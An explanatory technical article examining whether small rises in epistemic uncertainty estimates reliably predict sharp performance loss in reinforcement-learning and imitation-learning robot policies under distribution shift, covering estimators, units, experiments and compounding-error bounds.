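# Whether small rises in epistemic uncertainty reliably predict large performance loss under distribution shift

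## What the claim says and what would make it true

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. In robots and game-playing programs, the policy is usually a neural network that learns either by trial and error against a reward (reinforcement learning) or by copying recorded demonstrations (imitation learning). The network returns an action for any input, even one unlike its training data, and you can't tell from the action alone whether the data supported it. Researchers have therefore developed methods that also estimate the policy's epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that comes from a lack of relevant training data.

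The claim is that when a model's epistemic uncertainty rises even slightly above its usual range on familiar inputs, its performance is about to fall sharply. An operator who could rely on this would stop a robot, or send a person to help it, after one small early rise. The research literature contains parts of this claim but not the whole, and readers can easily mistake evidence for one part for evidence for another.

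For example, a robot arm might learn to pick up a mug and set it on a plate from demonstrations in which the mug is always on the left half of the table. Someone then puts the mug ten centimetres further right than it ever was in training.

### The terms

Each attempt the arm makes is an episode. Reinforcement learning scores an episode by its return, the total reward the policy collects, often with later rewards counting for less. The mug task is pass or fail, so evaluators can use the success rate instead. A policy failure is an episode in which the policy doesn't complete its task or earns a return below a threshold the evaluators set in advance.

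Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it meets in use. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise by splitting one step of interaction into five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

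The letters stand for the state of the world, the observation, the action, the next state and the reward. A shift occurs when the mechanism behind at least one factor changes. Moving the mug changes the distribution of starting states. Knocking the camera changes how states turn into observations, and filling the mug with water changes how the world responds to an action. Running the network at lower numerical precision can change which action it outputs, and a new scoring rule changes the reward.

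Wibowo and colleagues treat a drop in performance as an effect of a shift rather than part of its definition. This helps because a definition that included lost performance would make the claim partly true by definition. Their sense of shift is narrower than the ordinary one in one respect, which is that it requires a mechanism to change. A robot arm that drifts, through its own small errors, into positions no demonstration covered has not undergone a shift in their sense. An uncertainty estimate may rise in that case too, so the wider sense is the one that matters for the claim.

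Uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give a fair coin toss as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because more data does not help predict how the coin will land. Someone who does not know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may be just as unsure, but that uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary would resolve it. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, describe a robot policy's epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about which actions the demonstrations imply in a given situation. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when demonstrators solve the task in several valid ways, or when contact between gripper and object has a random outcome. For example, if half the demonstrators took a mug by the handle and half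 by the rim, the spread of plausible actions at a familiar mug position is aleatoric.

The border between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less firm than the examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that an extra input feature can resolve what looked like irreducible randomness. For example, a robot arm with one camera at table height can't detect whether the mug is full, so the outcome looks random, but adding an overhead camera would resolve it.

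Researchers also disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes a case in which the data have ruled out all but two models, each completely certain. If the two contradict each other, epistemic uncertainty is large when defined by disagreement between models but close to zero when defined by the number of models remaining. Other researchers define it by how well the training data support the prediction. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) adds that existing methods capture different parts of the variance, and that bias matters as much as variance. It is therefore safer to refer to an uncertainty estimate, meaning the number a particular method computes, and to leave open how well that number represents epistemic uncertainty.

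### Unfamiliar, wrong, failing

Discussions of the claim tend to conflate three questions: whether an input is unfamiliar, whether the network's prediction is wrong, and whether the policy fails. Work on image classifiers already separates the first two. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should be judged by whether it discards incorrect predictions, which it calls out-of-model-scope detection, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs well can give a false impression of safety. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that the two tasks differ even on the training data, which often contain examples the classifier gets wrong.

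A network's uncertainty also doesn't establish whether an input is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs. It may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs. A familiar input can also be ambiguous, such as a blurred photograph of an ordinary cat. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package for comparing uncertainty methods, therefore tests the rejection of likely errors separately from the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

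A policy adds a further step, because the arm acts many times per attempt and can often recover from a wrong prediction. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) argues that recent imitation policies can often cope with brief and mild unfamiliarity, but that several unfamiliar observations in a row are likely to lead to compounding errors the policy cannot recover from. Its method therefore aggregates the unfamiliarity score over a sliding time window. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that roboticists should consider how competent the whole robot is in unfamiliar conditions, not just how the learned component behaves in isolation.

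For the mug, the answers can combine in at least these ways:

| Situation | Input unfamiliar? | Prediction wrong? | Policy fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual place, mug in a new colour | Yes | No | No |
| Mug just outside the training area; grasp 1 cm off, but the fingers still close round it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mug 10 cm outside the training area; the gripper closes on air | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual place, handle turned in a way the demonstrations cover but the network never learned | No | Yes | Yes |
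| Usual place, correct grasp, the mug slips by chance | No | No | Yes |

The claim uses an estimate that mostly concerns the left-hand column to predict an outcome in the right-hand one. An estimate that tracked unfamiliarity perfectly would rise for the recoloured mug, where the policy needs no help, and stay low for the turned handle, where it does. Keller and colleagues say of their own method that unfamiliar inputs can be harmless, and that low uncertainty at a demonstrated observation does not establish that the policy learned to act there. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) reaches a similar position from decision theory. A model's uncertainty describes its own beliefs, and only an outside check, such as actual episodes, connects it to performance.

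### How small is a small rise?

Suppose the arm's uncertainty estimate is the standard deviation of several predictions of where to grasp, and it rises 20%, from 0.10 to 0.12. If the engineers had reported the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, it would have risen 44%, from 0.0100 to 0.0144. Both measures are reasonable. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the appropriate measure follows from the loss function of the decision at hand. Squared error leads to variance, and logarithmic loss leads to entropy. For a normal distribution, the entropy would rise from about −0.88 to −0.70, and a percentage rise from a negative number is meaningless.

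A claim such as "a 20% rise in uncertainty halves the success rate" depends on whether uncertainty is reported as a standard deviation or a variance. A 20% rise in standard deviation is a 44% rise in variance, so reporting the variance makes success appear to fall less steeply as uncertainty rises, even though the robot performs the same.

A percentage rise also doesn't show how much the estimate normally varies. If the estimate for familiar mug positions is normally distributed with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.008, a value of 0.12 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, beyond the 99th percentile, and an engineer would be right to investigate. If the standard deviation were 0.04, the same value would be near the 69th percentile, and nearly a third of familiar inputs would exceed it.

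A better practice is to state every rise relative to the in-distribution range, the spread of the estimate on held-out situations drawn like the training data. With u for the new value, m for the median of the familiar values and q for their 99th percentile, one convenient form is

ρ = (u − m) / (q − m)

so that ρ is 0 at the median and 1 at the top of the range. For the move to 0.12, ρ comes to about 1.07 when familiar values are tightly bunched and about 0.21 when they are not. Only the tightly bunched case is a rise "slightly above the range" in the sense of the claim. Where exactly "slightly" ends is a convention; ρ = 2 would be a reasonable limit, provided the evaluators choose it before they see the outcomes. Percentiles alone would not do, because they stop discriminating once a value exceeds everything in the familiar sample. The ratio still shifts somewhat if one squares the estimate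 first, so a study has to report which version it used.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) is one precedent for building such a range from familiar behaviour. It sets its failure thresholds using bands computed on successful runs under familiar conditions. The sample has to be held out from training because some estimates fall to a floor on the observations the policy learned from (the method of Keller and colleagues does so by construction), and a range built on those observations would be far too narrow. The range may also have to vary over the episode, since an estimate that is normal during grasping could be highly unusual while the arm is still moving through empty air.

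The size of a performance loss also depends on the baseline. A return that falls from 300 to 240 has dropped by 20%, but if a policy that does nothing collects 200, the trained policy has lost 60% of its advantage over doing nothing. This is less of a problem for success rates, which have a natural zero.

### Four statements in one

Once the units are fixed, the claim consists of four statements, about direction, steepness, reliability and generality. Evidence for one may not settle the others.

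The claim about direction is that uncertainty rises as performance falls. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) comes close to this in its requirements for a good estimate: epistemic uncertainty should be greater in environments very different from the training environment, and an agent should assign more of it where it does not generalize. A given method may or may not meet these requirements. To test direction, one measures uncertainty and performance under many conditions and checks whether they rank the conditions in opposite orders. Rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and ignores units, measures this directly. The conditions should include harmless novelties like the recoloured mug, since otherwise an estimate that only tracks unfamiliarity could appear to predict failure.

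Direction can hold without steepness. If success fell by two percentage points each time the uncertainty estimate doubled, the rank correlation would still be perfect. Steepness is the stronger claim that a rise in uncertainty that is small relative to the in-distribution range goes with a large loss in performance. Comparing the usual mug positions with one distant position cannot establish steepness, because two points are compatible with a sudden drop, a steady decline or anything in between. Establishing it requires intermediate positions, with the mug one centimetre out, then two, then three, and enough of them where ρ is just above 1. Charpentier and colleagues propose a similar experiment that tracks reward and uncertainty together as a perturbation grows stronger.

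A large average loss does not by itself make the next episode predictable. If success drops from 90% to 45% among episodes with ρ near 1.1, almost half of those episodes still go well, and the uncertainty estimate may not show which ones. To be reliable, the relation must hold case by case, with few misses and few false alarms. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw the same contrast with a patient who cares about the reliability of her own test result and takes little comfort in the test's average reliability. Similarly, an uncertainty interval can be right 95% of the time overall because it is right everywhere except in one corner of the table, where it is always wrong.

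Pooling data from several tasks hides this problem. Keller and colleagues include in their comparisons a score based only on the number of demonstrations, 1/(1 + n) for a task with n of them. This score may order tasks correctly from well covered to barely covered, but it is the same for every episode of a task, so it could never pick out the badly placed mug. Evidence for reliability therefore has to come from individual episodes within the same task, with a threshold fixed beforehand and counts of both failures without an alarm and alarms without a failure. The alarm also has to come early enough to act on, which rules out a score that jumps only as the mug hits the floor.

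An uncertainty estimate can also be reliable without small rises predicting large losses. Suppose it rises to ten times its usual range before every failure and at no other time. It would predict failure very well, but it would not support the claim about small rises, because there would be none to observe.

Generality means that the other three statements hold across algorithms and kinds of shift. Wibowo and colleagues insist that robustness under one kind of shift does not establish robustness under another, and the same caution applies to a warning signal. A result for moved mugs covers changed starting states, but not a slipped camera or a heavier mug. Timing also matters, since Wibowo and colleagues distinguish a change between training and use from one that occurs while the policy is running, as when somebody nudges the mug during the reach. Evidence for generality would come from a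 grid of experiments that vary the training algorithm, uncertainty method and type of shift, with results for each combination as well as the overall average. Even then, some of the statements may generalize better than others. If one policy loses half its successes at ρ = 1.2 and another loses none, but both have the highest uncertainty estimates where performance is worst, then direction has generalized across the two systems but steepness has not.

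## How uncertainty is computed for a policy

An uncertainty estimate applies to a particular prediction, and a robot's software may make several. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, so its uncertainty might concern how far the mug tips when the gripper touches it. The policy network outputs an action, so its uncertainty concerns where the gripper should go. Many reinforcement learning methods also train a value network, or critic, which predicts the return the policy will collect from the current state onwards. Engineers can apply most of the methods below to any of these networks, but the estimates need not rise together. For example, several copies of a policy might all reach for a wet mug in the same way even though the world model was trained on no data about wet mugs.

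### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train for the same task from different random starting weights, sometimes on different samples of the data. Where data are plentiful, training pushes every member towards the same prediction. Elsewhere the predictions still depend on the starting weights, so they tend to spread out. If M members predict f₁(x), …, f_M(x) for an input x, their mean and variance are

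μ(x) = (1/M) Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

σ²(x) = (1/M) Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − μ(x))²

and the variance, or its square root, is the ensemble disagreement.

Suppose five networks predict where the arm should grasp the mug, in centimetres from the left edge of the table, and the mug was never beyond 30 cm in the demonstrations.

| Mug position | Five predictions (cm) | Mean | Variance (cm²) | Standard deviation (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
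| 20 cm, familiar | 19.8, 20.1, 20.0, 19.9, 20.2 | 20.0 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 40 cm, unfamiliar | 35, 41, 38, 33, 38 | 37.0 | 7.6 | 2.76 |

The standard deviation is about 20 times larger at the unfamiliar position, and the variance is 380 times larger. Some software divides by M − 1 instead of M, which makes the variance of a five-member ensemble 25% larger. The mean prediction at 40 cm is wrong by 3 cm, which is close to the standard deviation, but the formula does not require them to match. If all five members had predicted 31 cm, the disagreement would be zero and the error would be 9 cm.

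Five members also give a noisy estimate of the variance. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) shows that for idealised, infinitely wide value networks, the variance across M + 1 members follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with M degrees of freedom. Its standard deviation is √(2/M) times its mean, or 71% of the mean for five members and 24% for 35. Two five-member ensembles trained from different random seeds could therefore give quite different uncertainty estimates for the same mug position. Comparisons between nearby positions within one ensemble should be steadier, because the same members make both predictions. An in-distribution range should therefore come from the same trained ensemble as the uncertainty estimates an engineer compares with it.

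For a classifier, which outputs probabilities, the usual measure of disagreement is mutual information:

I(x) = H[(1/M) Σᵢ pᵢ(x)] − (1/M) Σᵢ H[pᵢ(x)]

Here pᵢ(x) is member i's set of class probabilities, and H is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is largest when the classes are equally likely. The formula takes the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose five networks predict whether a grasp will hold. If each gives a probability of 0.5, both terms are 0.69 nats (natural-logarithm units) and the mutual information is zero, because all five predictions are the same. If they give 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the second term falls to 0.40 and the mutual information is 0.29. Mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or of the number of members, whichever is smaller.

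### Estimates that need only one policy

Monte Carlo dropout avoids training several networks. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of neurons at each step. The Monte Carlo version leaves it on in use, runs the same input through the network T times, and computes the variance of the outputs ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T:

σ²(x) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ)²

Monte Carlo dropout applies the ensemble formula to randomly thinned versions of one network. It requires training only one network, but each decision still takes T forward passes, one per thinned version.

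Random network distillation measures unfamiliarity more directly. An engineer creates a network g with random weights, freezes it, and trains a second network f to reproduce g's outputs on the training data. The estimate is the remaining error,

e(x) = ½ (f(x) − g(x))²

which should be small where f had data to learn from and larger elsewhere. Since g's outputs have no meaning, neither does the unit of e. A value of 0.3 can be interpreted only against values from familiar inputs.

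Keller and colleagues instead use the trained policy's embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes internally from each observation. Keller and colleagues treat these as inputs to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby inputs have similar outputs, and take its posterior variance as the estimate. In its standard form the variance is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [k(X, X) + λI]⁻¹ k(X, x)

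where X is the set of stored training embeddings, λ is a noise term, and k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²) is a Gaussian kernel, which measures similarity. The length ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With a single stored embedding and no noise, the variance is 0 at that embedding, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ, 0.98 at 2ℓ and 0.9999 at 3ℓ. It can never exceed 1.

This formula doesn't use the demonstrators' actions. Two demonstrations with the same embedding and opposite actions would lower the variance just as much as two with matching actions, so the estimate measures only how well the data cover a situation. It also depends on which situations the policy's embedding treats as similar. If the embedding barely changes when the mug moves, the estimate will barely change either.

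What happens far from the data is partly a design choice. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) describes a robot that learns how hazards push it off course, and writes its predictive variance as

σ²(x) = σₙ² + φ(x)ᵀ Σ_w φ(x)

The noise term σₙ² is aleatoric, and the other term is epistemic. Σ_w describes uncertainty about the model's weights, and φ(x) is a set of features that are non-zero only in the area where a hazard is expected to act. Where the features are zero, the epistemic term is also zero, no matter how little data the robot has there. This prevents false alarms in open space, but it also means the epistemic term would give no warning of a hazard that acts outside the expected area.

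### Robot policies that generate actions by flow

Many recent generalist robot policies, which carry out a range of tasks from language instructions, produce actions by flow matching. The policy starts from random noise and moves it in small steps along a learned velocity field until it becomes an action. Different starting noise can lead to different valid actions, so variation in the final actions can be purely aleatoric.

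Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare the velocity fields of several policies instead. They draw a noise sample and let policy i move it towards an action. At each intermediate point they also compute the velocity that policy j would give at exactly the same point, and square the difference between the two. For one pair of policies and N steps, the velocity-field disagreement is

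D(i, j) ≈ (1/N) Σₛ [s / (1 − s)] ‖vᵢ(xₛ, o) − vⱼ(xₛ, o)‖²

where o is the observation, s runs from 0 at pure noise towards 1 at the finished action, and xₛ is the partly formed action on policy i's path. The final score averages this over noise samples and over all ordered pairs of policies. The weight s/(1 − s) is 0 at the start and 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement about the finished action counts far more than disagreement about how to leave the noise.

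The formula comes from mutual information. Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and Römer and colleagues first show that its average over pairs of policies is an approximate upper bound on the mutual information. They then prove that, for ideal velocity fields, this divergence equals an integral of the weighted squared differences, which the sum above approximates. Using the bound also avoids a limit on mutual information, which can't exceed log 2 (about 0.69) for two policies, while the pairwise divergence can keep growing as they disagree more.

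Training several such policies from scratch would take a great deal of compute. Römer and colleagues instead fine-tune one pre-trained policy twice, with the data in a different order each time, so the two copies may not disagree where they inherited the same error from pre-training. In their real-robot tests, the second policy added 89 milliseconds to each decision, which then took 1.53 times as long as with the base policy alone. With four policies, each decision took 2.48 times as long. Balanced accuracy at detecting failures, which averages the accuracy on failed and successful episodes, rose from 0.73 with two policies to 0.78 with four. Adding random noise to one policy's weights, instead of using a second policy, took 29 milliseconds in a stripped-down version and reached 0.68.

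Another approach estimates the uncertainty in the weights of a network's last layer and carries it through the steps that turn noise into an action. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) proves that when BayesDiff, an earlier method of this kind, is applied to flow-based policies, its total variance shrinks in proportion to 1/T as the number of steps T grows. Going from 10 steps to 20 would roughly halve the estimate, even with the same policy and observation. This happens because BayesDiff ignores the correlation between the partly formed action and the weights, which exists because the same weights act at every step. Errors that ought to add up then average out like independent noise. The paper's correction tracks this correlation.

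### From one step to the whole return

All of these scores can describe a single moment, but the claim about performance concerns a whole episode. Zanger and colleagues call an estimate myopic if it ignores the uncertainty the policy will encounter later. Their example is a chain of states, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, with data in which the agent always took action a. If a policy takes a in s₁ and s₂ and then b in s₃, random network distillation would give a low value in s₁, because the data contain action a there. But the return from s₁ depends on what follows b, which the data don't cover. Likewise, the first second of the arm's reach may look exactly like the demonstrations when the mug is somewhere the gripper has never been.

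A value network predicts this long-run return. Its prediction Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s should satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Training adjusts the left side towards the right, a procedure known as temporal-difference learning. Because each value depends on the next one, ignorance about a late state passes back to earlier states. The variance across an ensemble of value networks therefore includes uncertainty about the future, though at the cost of training the whole ensemble.

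Universal value-function uncertainties, the method Zanger and colleagues propose, aim to get the same information from one trained network. As in random network distillation, there is a frozen random network g and a trained network f. This time f learns by temporal differences from an artificial reward,

r_g = g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives g(s, a) = r_g + γ g(s′, a′), so g is exactly the value function for this reward. If the data cover everything the policy will do, f can recover g and the squared error (f − g)² falls to zero. In the chain, however, f never receives an update for action b in s₃, and the error there passes back:

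f(s₂, a) − g(s₂, a) = γ [f(s₃, b) − g(s₃, b)]

With γ = 0.7, the squared error at s₂ is 49% of that at the gap, and at s₁ it is 24%. With γ = 0.99, it would still be about 37% at a state 50 steps before the gap. Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance across an ensemble of value networks. Real networks are finite, so experiments have to check whether this holds for them.

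The experiment uses a grid world where the agent must open a door of a given colour. The training data came from a policy that was expert except in certain situations. For example, it could not open doors on the north wall. At the start of each episode, the agent could reject some door colours and then had to attempt one of the rest. On the largest grids, rejecting colours at random gave an average return of 3.39. Rejecting those with the highest ensemble disagreement gave 4.64 with 3 members, 6.09 with 15 and 6.53 with 35, and the new method reached 6.72. An agent using random network distillation got 2.25, worse than rejecting at random, but a version with an added prior term reached 5.64, so random network distillation alone does not explain the plain version's poor result.

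Value uncertainty is not a prediction of low return. If the data contain many complete episodes of an arm dropping the mug, a value network can learn that low return accurately, and its uncertainty will be low. High uncertainty means that the data don't determine the return, so the policy may still succeed. Policies that learn by copying demonstrations usually have no value network, so an engineer would have to define a reward and train one.

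### Ensembles and dropout in experiments

Some early evidence on these methods comes from very small problems. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a 12 × 4 grid to walk from the left half to a goal in the right half, then tested them with the two sides swapped. They compared two forms of Monte Carlo dropout with two bootstrap ensembles. Each member of a bootstrap ensemble trains on its own random subset of the data. In this study, the ten members were separate outputs of one shared network. One ensemble added a frozen random function, called a prior, to each member's output. Training has to cancel the prior where there are data, but elsewhere the prior keeps the members' outputs different.

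Both ensembles gave higher uncertainty in the swapped environment than in the familiar one throughout 10,000 training episodes, and their uncertainty in the familiar environment fell as data accumulated. With dropout, uncertainty sometimes rose during training and at some stages was higher in the familiar environment than in the swapped one. Sedlmeier and colleagues cite an earlier argument that ordinary dropout should behave this way, because the spread of its outputs need not narrow as data accumulate. They had expected a variant that learns its own dropout rates to do better, but it did not.

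A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), made the changes gradual, moving the start and goal step by step in a grid world and the landing pad in a simulated lunar lander. It labelled a state unfamiliar if its uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above the training average. It scored the labels by F1, which combines the share of "unfamiliar" labels that were correct with the share of unfamiliar states caught. In the grid world, the ensembles' F1 ranged from 0.674 for the mildest change to 0.958 for the fifth, while dropout's ranged from 0.020 to 0.738 with no clear relation to the size of the change. If familiar and unfamiliar states were equally common, a detector that labelled every state unfamiliar would score 0.67, so the ensembles' result on the mildest change is weak evidence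 that they could detect a small shift.

In the same experiments, the ensemble's average uncertainty rose and its return fell as the environment changed. With dropout, average uncertainty dropped sharply between the second and third changes even though return was also falling. These results are averages over 30 runs with small networks in deterministic environments, so they are evidence about whether uncertainty tends to rise as return falls, but not about how reliably it does so in a single episode.

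The advantage of ensembles did not carry over to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that trains a policy and a value network together, using only recent episodes from the current policy. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested several methods on four simulated walking and swimming robots and four Atari games. They measured policy uncertainty as the standard deviation of the members' action outputs, averaged over the action's components, and value uncertainty as the standard deviation of the members' predicted returns. To create unfamiliar states, they altered the robots' physics or used scenes from advanced game levels that the agents had never reached.

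The four-member ensembles trained by Bykovets and colleagues barely learned the tasks. On a two-legged walking robot, the ensemble's average return was 129, against 2,959 for ordinary PPO. On a four-legged robot, its value uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.17, so unfamiliar states usually received lower uncertainty than familiar ones. The AUROC was 0.97 on the two-legged robot, but Bykovets and colleagues attribute this to a collapsed policy whose familiar states hardly varied. Dropout was also erratic, with value-uncertainty AUROCs from 0.31 to 0.93. Masksembles, whose members share part of one network, did better overall, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.88.

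Bykovets and colleagues blame the way PPO collects its data. Their ensemble members learned from a shared pool of episodes, so most of each member's training data came from the other members' policies. Training the members separately caused a different problem. On the swimming robot, the mean return was 171 when one policy chose the actions and 0.38 when the researchers averaged the policies' actions. The AUROC for value uncertainty was below 0.35 in all four environments where they trained members separately. Separately trained policies visit different states and earn different returns, so their value networks can disagree even about states that are well covered in every member's training data.

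Later work mostly still measures uncertainty as disagreement between ensemble members, but builds the members differently. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (2024), which studies learning from a fixed dataset, reports that five-member ensembles with dropout learned no effective policy in any setting tested, and suggests that five members were too few to estimate uncertainty reliably. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses disagreement between critics to detect unfamiliar situations.

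In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) also found that, on an artificial prediction problem, the disagreement of an ordinary ten-member ensemble collapsed between clusters of training data. An ensemble trained on arm demonstrations at 5 cm and 25 cm could likewise show little disagreement at 15 cm if its members all interpolate in much the same way. A prior built from a Gaussian kernel kept uncertainty high between the clusters. In value networks, however, they found that such priors leak into the temporal-difference targets as noise, so they had to train separate parts of the network for the reward and the prior. On a simulated pole-balancing task, this improved the detection of unfamiliar states and the correlation between uncertainty and value error.

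### What to record about an estimator

Anyone who reports a rise in uncertainty should first record what quantity was estimated, its unit, how many networks the estimate needed, how much computation it required per decision, and how it behaves far from the training data.

| Estimator | What it measures | Unit | Networks to train | Cost per decision | Far from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble variance | Spread of predicted states, actions or values | Square of the prediction's unit | M | M passes | No ceiling unless the outputs have one |
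| Mutual information | Disagreement about class probabilities | Nats or bits | M | M passes | Capped by the number of classes and members |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Spread across thinned copies | Square of the prediction's unit | 1, with dropout | T passes | No ceiling unless the outputs have one |
| Random network distillation | Error in copying a random network | Arbitrary | 1 extra | 2 extra passes | No general ceiling |
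| Gaussian-process variance | Distance from stored embeddings | Fraction of the starting variance | None extra | Comparison with stored embeddings | Flattens at 1 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | Difference between action-generating flows | Approximately nats | 2 or more | 1.2 to 2.5 times the base policy's time | No general ceiling |
| Universal value-function uncertainties | Gaps in the data along the policy's future path | Arbitrary | 1 extra | 2 extra passes | No general ceiling |

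The record should also include settings that change the uncertainty value without changing the robot, such as the dropout rate, the kernel length ℓ, the layer that supplies the embeddings, and the number of steps in a flow. It should include the action limits too, because the variance across ensemble members can't exceed 1 if every action lies between −1 and 1.

An upper limit on uncertainty can make a performance loss look steeper than it is. In the example with a single stored embedding, moving from 2ℓ to 3ℓ raises the Gaussian-process variance by less than 2%. If the success rate fell from 60% to 10% over the same distance, it would drop sharply when plotted against uncertainty, even though it might decline steadily when plotted against the mug's distance.

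## Why a small rise could accompany a large loss

A policy acts many times in an episode, so a small change in its error rate per step can greatly change the outcome. Suppose the mug task takes 200 steps, each step has the same probability p of a fatal mistake, and the mistakes are independent. The arm then succeeds with probability (1 − p)^200, which is 82% when p is 0.001, 37% when p is 0.005 and 13% when p is 0.01. An increase in p of less than one percentage point, from 0.001 to 0.01, lowers the success rate by nearly 70 percentage points.

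These numbers support the claim less than they seem to, because p grew tenfold between the first and the last. An uncertainty estimate proportional to p would also have grown tenfold, which is not a small rise. A 20% rise in p, from 0.001 to 0.0012, lowers success only from 82% to 79%. In a long episode, a 20% rise lowers success by at most about 7 percentage points whatever the starting value of p, and a doubling lowers it by at most about 25.

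Compounding therefore makes the relation steep only if p rises much faster than the estimate or the in-distribution range is wide. For example, if familiar values have a median of 0.1 and a 99th percentile of 0.5, ρ = 1.1 corresponds to an estimate of 0.54, more than five times the median. If p is proportional to the estimate and equals 0.001 at the median, success would then be 34%.

The calculation also assumes that p stays elevated for the whole episode. If p is 0.01 for only 20 of the 200 steps and 0.001 for the rest, the arm still succeeds 68% of the time.

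### Errors that lead to more errors

Mistakes are rarely independent, because each one changes what the policy sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss of a policy trained on demonstrations can therefore grow with the square of the episode's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

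J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

where J is the expected cost of an episode of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The demonstrator's policy is π\*, the learned policy is π, and ε is the probability that π chooses a different action from the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator visits. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the episode is at most Tε. After that mistake, the policy may face situations that no demonstration covers and pay the full cost on every remaining step, which adds at most T. Multiplying the two gives T²ε.

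With T = 200, the bound allows a performance loss of up to 40 when ε is 0.001 and up to 200, the maximum for an episode, when ε is 0.005. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes this maximum in the bound as min{H, εH²}, where H is the number of steps, so the bound no longer limits the loss once ε reaches 1/H.

Ross and colleagues cite problems in which such losses do occur, which an upper bound alone doesn't show. In one, a sequence-prediction task from Kääriäinen, a program learns to predict each output from the correct previous output, but in use it has only its own previous prediction. The last column below applies Kääriäinen's formula to 200 steps.

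| Error rate per step | Success if any independent error is fatal | Extra cost the squared bound allows | Expected mistakes in Kääriäinen's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 82% | 40 | 18 |
| 0.005 | 37% | 200 | 57 |
| 0.01 | 13% | 200 | 76 |

If errors did not carry over, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.2, 1 and 2. Here ε is an average error rate in the situations the demonstrator encounters. The bound supports the claim only if the uncertainty estimate rises along with ε, which it might not.

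Errors can build up faster when actions are continuous, like the position of a gripper. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding errors as less harmful when states and actions are discrete, and credits Foster and colleagues with a change to the training loss that can remove the harmful dependence on episode length. For continuous control, it cites evidence that no change to the learning procedure avoids exponential compounding. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) analyses a deliberately hard case where the compounding factor over H steps is 1.05^(H−2), up to a cap. Below the cap, the factor is about 10 for 50 steps and 119 for 100.

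Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured how errors grow in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. In many states, Goyal disturbed one action by about the policy's typical error and tracked the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. When the robot replayed the rest of its actions without correction, the fitted growth over the first 8 steps was at least a doubling in 40% to 85% of states, depending on the task. Over 24 steps, the share was only 3% to 31%, because the gap usually grew early and then levelled off. The gap clearly shrank in at most 7% of states over either period.

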